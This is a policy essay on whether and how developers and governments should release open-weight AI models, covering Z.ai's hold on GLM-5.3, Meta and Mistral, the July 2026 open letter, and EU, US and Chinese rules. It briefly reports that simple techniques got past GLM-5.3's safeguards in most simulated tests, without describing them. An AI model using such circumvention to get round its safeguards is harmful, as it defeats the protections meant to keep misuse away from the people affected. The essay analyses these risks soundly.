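A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and offer the complete model to vetted users through an interface. This would be the best option here if it worked on large models, but the evidence is still limited. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with only about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues also don't know how later stages of training would affect the separation of sensitive knowledge from the rest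 of the model.

Both methods look more promising for biology than for cyberattacks. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding it to exploit it, and Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap so much. Z.ai attributes every gain of GLM-5.3 over GLM-5.2 to training that came after the base model, and writes that cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. Filtering the text a model is first trained on would probably not prevent a skill it learns later through practice.

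### What two weeks can achieve

Z.ai responded to that unexpected ability by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay was much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
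| What the developer held back | The larger versions | The whole model | The weights |
| Who had access first | Research partners | Vetted security organisations | Selected launch partners |
| When the weights came out | In stages over nine months | Anthropic has not published them | After two weeks |

During the hold, Z.ai tested the model with its partners and strengthened its safeguards. It said that the safeguards screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and that only verified users would get the most sensitive functions. These controls work only on Z.ai's own servers, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model after it released the weights on 28 August.

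A model still refuses some requests after its weights are released, but in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. According to the Chinese outlet IT Home (2026), the model's licence also requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before they offer it to others as a service, but this requirement applies to few criminals.

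A two-week hold is long enough to run tests, brief partners and cancel the release if the results are alarming. Much of a hold's value comes from the option to cancel, which depends on the developer knowing in advance what result would make it stop. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for making that decision, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Z.ai announced an approximate release date together with its hold, which must have made cancelling harder.

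The two-week hold gave defenders very little extra time. AISI estimates that open models already trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, so defenders who can use the best closed models have had that long to prepare. The hold lengthened their lead by roughly a tenth. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks may be enough to report such flaws, but Google's security researchers usually give a company 90 days to fix one, and users then have to install the fix.

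A commentary in Lawfare (2026) calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on tightening cybersecurity. A longer delay before release would give them some of the time they need to do that. But if one developer waits six months on its own, someone else may publish an equivalent model in the meantime, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-2.

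The mismatch is far worse in biology, where a defence may take years. In Anthropic's statement on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei argues that rigorous testing before release should determine whether a model would help attackers more than defenders. Two weeks of testing could reveal a dangerous ability, but no vaccine programme could finish in that time.

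## Who decides when developers and governments disagree

Z.ai decided for itself how long to delay and when GLM-5.3 was ready. Seger and colleagues don't want to leave such decisions to developers. Their fifth recommendation is that governments enforce safety measures when the stakes are high, either by holding developers liable for harm or by regulating what they must do before release.

Liability is cheaper and more flexible, but a court can act only after someone is harmed, and the victims have to show that the developer was responsible for what a criminal did with its model. Seger and colleagues cite a 1999 case in which a federal court in New York held that gun makers could be liable for distributing guns in ways that let criminals get them. New York's highest court rejected that basis for liability two years later, which suggests that a similar claim against an AI developer might be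 hard to win. A small developer also couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Regulation can require tests, notice to the government or a licence before anyone downloads the weights. This is a decisive advantage when a release can't be reversed. But regulation costs more to comply with than liability, and the companies it covers may gain undue influence over the regulator. Seger and colleagues warn that a company might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over its competitors. They don't recommend a particular mix of liability and regulation.

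### How readers received the 2023 report

Others were already making that accusation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected quotations from the debate in the months after the report. In one, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says that lobbyists for large companies are promoting licences partly to avoid competing with open source. CSET put a sentence from Seger and colleagues' abstract under the heading "In Opposition to Opening Models". The heading fits badly, since Seger and colleagues begin the sentence by granting that open-sourcing has brought substantial net benefits. CSET did add that dividing the debate into two camps oversimplifies it.

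In online discussion of the report, some readers who were worried about AI safety asked whether the danger comes from publishing highly capable models or from building them at all, since a closed model can also leak or be misused.

*Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, July 2024) sets out seven points on which 18 experts from different sides of the debate, including Seger, found common ground at a meeting organised by the Carnegie Endowment. The experts accepted open release as a lasting and useful practice, but thought a few models might call for "precautionary friction", such as a staged release. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly shouldn't have. They did not settle who should take part in release decisions or what power those people should have.

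Seger, who now works at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the article. In 2023 she and her co-authors had stressed that open release does little to give the public a say in decisions about AI. Her emphasis has changed, but the two positions are compatible, because a downloadable model can weaken a few companies' hold on the technology without giving anyone a say in what those companies build next.

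### What Meta and Mistral gained from openness

Mark Zuckerberg defended open release in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta published it with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that well-resourced institutions running them at scale could keep smaller bad actors in check. He also thought that closing American models would do little to keep them from China, because its spies could steal the weights anyway.

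Mark Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's own interest in releasing Llama. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving Llama away didn't undercut a product it was selling. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed AI, because Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones.

Less than two years later, Meta introduced a closed flagship model, Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares rose 6% that day. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level for release in its own Meta AI service. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Meta as saying that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

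Meta concluded that a model can be safe enough behind a company's filters but too dangerous without them, a conclusion Seger and colleagues had said developers should be prepared to reach. Meta also had a commercial reason to close the model after spending billions of dollars on a new AI group, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

In August 2026 Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained on Spark's outputs, under a standard open-source licence. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, reports that Meta promised the weights "soon" and announced a newer version before they arrived. By late September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) was citing Glimmer as an open model small enough for a personal device. Meta now keeps its strongest model closed and publishes weaker ones, much as OpenAI does.

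Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, used openness to get noticed. It released its Mixtral model in December 2023 through BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US government agency, notes that BitTorrent's designers built it to prevent any one party from controlling it.

Before EU negotiators settled the AI Act, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the law should regulate products that use AI rather than the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy also resisted binding rules for the models. Mistral, a small company trying to catch up with Google and OpenAI, had much to gain from light rules. The final law exempted many open models from some of the paperwork.

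In February 2024 Mistral released its best model, Mistral Large, as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because Mistral's supporters had presented it as an independent, open European alternative to American companies. So a company can also use openness as a pretext, invoking it to escape rules and then closing its best model.

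Mistral has published some models and kept others closed. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national or regional language projects built wholly or partly on its models, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. These projects show that publishing models has benefited the public, whatever Mistral's motives were.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the price. Less than a week after its release, according to RedMonk, the US Treasury secretary and the White House science adviser raised the possibility of imposing sanctions or banning American companies from using Chinese models. Officials accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

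On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the following week.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that closed models create single points of failure, and that premature restrictions would drive innovation abroad. They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". They also defend distillation as a normal technique, though Meta's licence for Llama 2 had forbidden using its output to improve a competing model.

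Many of the companies that support open models would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run these models, IBM sells consulting services for them, and start-ups save money by using them. Kimi K3, for example, costs about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Google and OpenAI have less obvious motives, because both keep their leading models closed.

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that didn't sign. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses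 from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei asked for three other measures: stricter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Start-up and university models below the capability threshold would be exempt. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) also prefers mandatory testing of every developer's models to a ban on Chinese ones.

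Amodei's rejection of the ban counts against Sacks's accusation, since a ban would have helped Anthropic directly. But the accusation has some basis, because controls on chips and distillation would hold back Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Even a neutral test would be harder for an open model to pass, because only the developer of a closed model can count its filters and monitoring among the protections, as Meta's assessment of Muse Spark shows.

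AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to rules of this kind because they burden developers who can't control how their models are later used. It proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk. The rules do burden these developers more, but that reflects a real difference in what they can do after release, so it's a poor reason to drop the test.

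The letter's signatories and Amodei both oppose a ban and favour rigorous evaluation, but they differ on timing. The signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harm, while Amodei wants tests before release to show whether harm is likely. Waiting for demonstrated harm is often sensible when a company can recall its software, but with released weights, the first proof of harm may come from a model nobody can withdraw.

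### Concentration of power

Three companies handle about 88% of the requests that US businesses send to AI models through paid interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an open-model developer that signed the July letter. The figure excludes models that businesses run on their own machines, so the three companies' share of all AI use is lower. Even so, a few suppliers in this market could raise prices or refuse customers.

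A government can also use that concentration. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide for nearly three weeks. The ability to cut off access like this is the main attraction of closed models for someone worried about misuse, but it is also the main reason for a hospital in another country to avoid them.

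A downloaded copy protects its owner against such an order, but not against the developer's next decision. Projects that had built on Llama found in April 2026 that Meta's new flagship was closed. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms business, where profit and dependence come from everything sold around the product. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) cites Huawei's marketing of DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa. The institute still favours open models for middle-sized countries, provided they build the skills and tools to adapt models from several suppliers.

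Independence from American companies is a strong reason to have good open models, but it supports publishing the most dangerous model only if the next most capable one would leave users dependent. A hospital that wants this independence, for example, doesn't usually need a model that can break into a browser.

### Security through outside scrutiny

The July signatories compare open models to open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. Seger and colleagues had already argued that a published model is harder to repair than open-source software, and that repairs may never reach its users. Bateman and colleagues add that an expert can fully analyse a program's behaviour by reading its code, but no one can yet do the same for a model by reading its weights.

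Amodei goes further and doubts that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He overstates the signatories' position when he describes them as claiming that open models "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they do state without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability.

The evidence that open weights help outside scrutiny is better for some kinds of scrutiny than for others. Outside researchers have used open weights to develop and break safeguards, and Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate the attack on its systems. Neither benefit requires publishing the strongest model immediately, since vetted researchers could examine it first.

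### If others will publish anyway

A company that withholds a model may only lose customers to a less careful one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) applies this argument to countries, warning that American rules penalising open models would cede leadership in them to others. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in mid-2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, so the figure is better evidence of how fast use can shift than of how far it has shifted overall.

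Suppose five developers could each build the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 80% chance of withholding it. The chance that nobody publishes it is only 33%. If one developer commits firmly to withholding it, the chance rises to 41%. A national law that binds three of them raises it to 64%, and only a rule that binds all five guarantees that nobody publishes the model.

Restraint by one company is still useful, mostly because it buys time. The likelihood that others will publish their models doesn't justify skipping the tests, because a developer that hasn't tested its model doesn't know whether it is more dangerous than theirs.

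Amodei accepts that testing would be effective only if it were global and included even the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because they threaten China too. Whether Chinese developers keep publishing their models depends largely on the Chinese government, though people who call restraint futile often assume they will continue whatever happens.

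### What governments can do before and after publication

The NTIA report of July 2024 was the US government's first full answer to whether it should restrict open models. After reviewing 332 public comments, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, agree on warning signs, track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and be ready to act. The agency acknowledged that under this plan, proof of danger might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model.

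The EU's AI Act sets requirements that apply before a developer publishes a model, but it waives some documentation duties if the developer releases the weights under a free and open-source licence. A licence like Llama 2's, which restricted use by the largest companies, doesn't qualify. Even exempt developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per weight for each token of training text, so the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, would have taken about 8 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model, almost four times the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify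 the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

A developer doesn't need the European Commission's permission to publish a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The prospect of a fine may make a developer careful before publishing. An order to withdraw an open model would remove it from official channels but would not remove existing copies.

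American policy in late 2026 is harder to describe. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan treated open models as a way to spread American influence, and by September 2026 Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But a June executive order set up a voluntary framework that can give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. An October article in Lawfare argued that this framework and the order against Anthropic amount to a licensing system in practice.

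In September six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments do not bind Moonshot or Z.ai. A compulsory licence for American weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing law regardless.

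China encourages open release but has not promised to allow it forever. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness, then for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees an unresolved tension between these goals. Open release wins Chinese companies investors, staff and customers abroad, and it suits developers that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. But the government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights at any time, so it evidently found the risk of releasing Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster thinks a threat to China's own computer systems could change that.

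On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, added that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. If the final rules treat the first release of a model's weights as an export, officials could review the release before anyone abroad downloads the model.

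| Government | Before publication | After publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, as NTIA advised in 2024 | Gather evidence and agree on warning signs | Monitor, and restrict later models if necessary |
| European Union | Require notice, testing and risk reduction for the most powerful models | Fine the developer or restrict the model's sale in the EU |
| US, late 2026 | Test models under voluntary agreements; use export orders against American developers | Restrict use by American companies or impose sanctions |
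| China | Block a release; require registration or a licence under the draft controls | Control use at home, but not copies abroad |

A government has the most power over a model when the developer is on its territory and still holds the only copy. Since the strongest open models in late 2026 are Chinese, only the Chinese government can reliably stop the next one before publication. The US and EU can threaten penalties, reduce the market for the model, and use the months before its release to fix weaknesses in the systems it could be used to attack.
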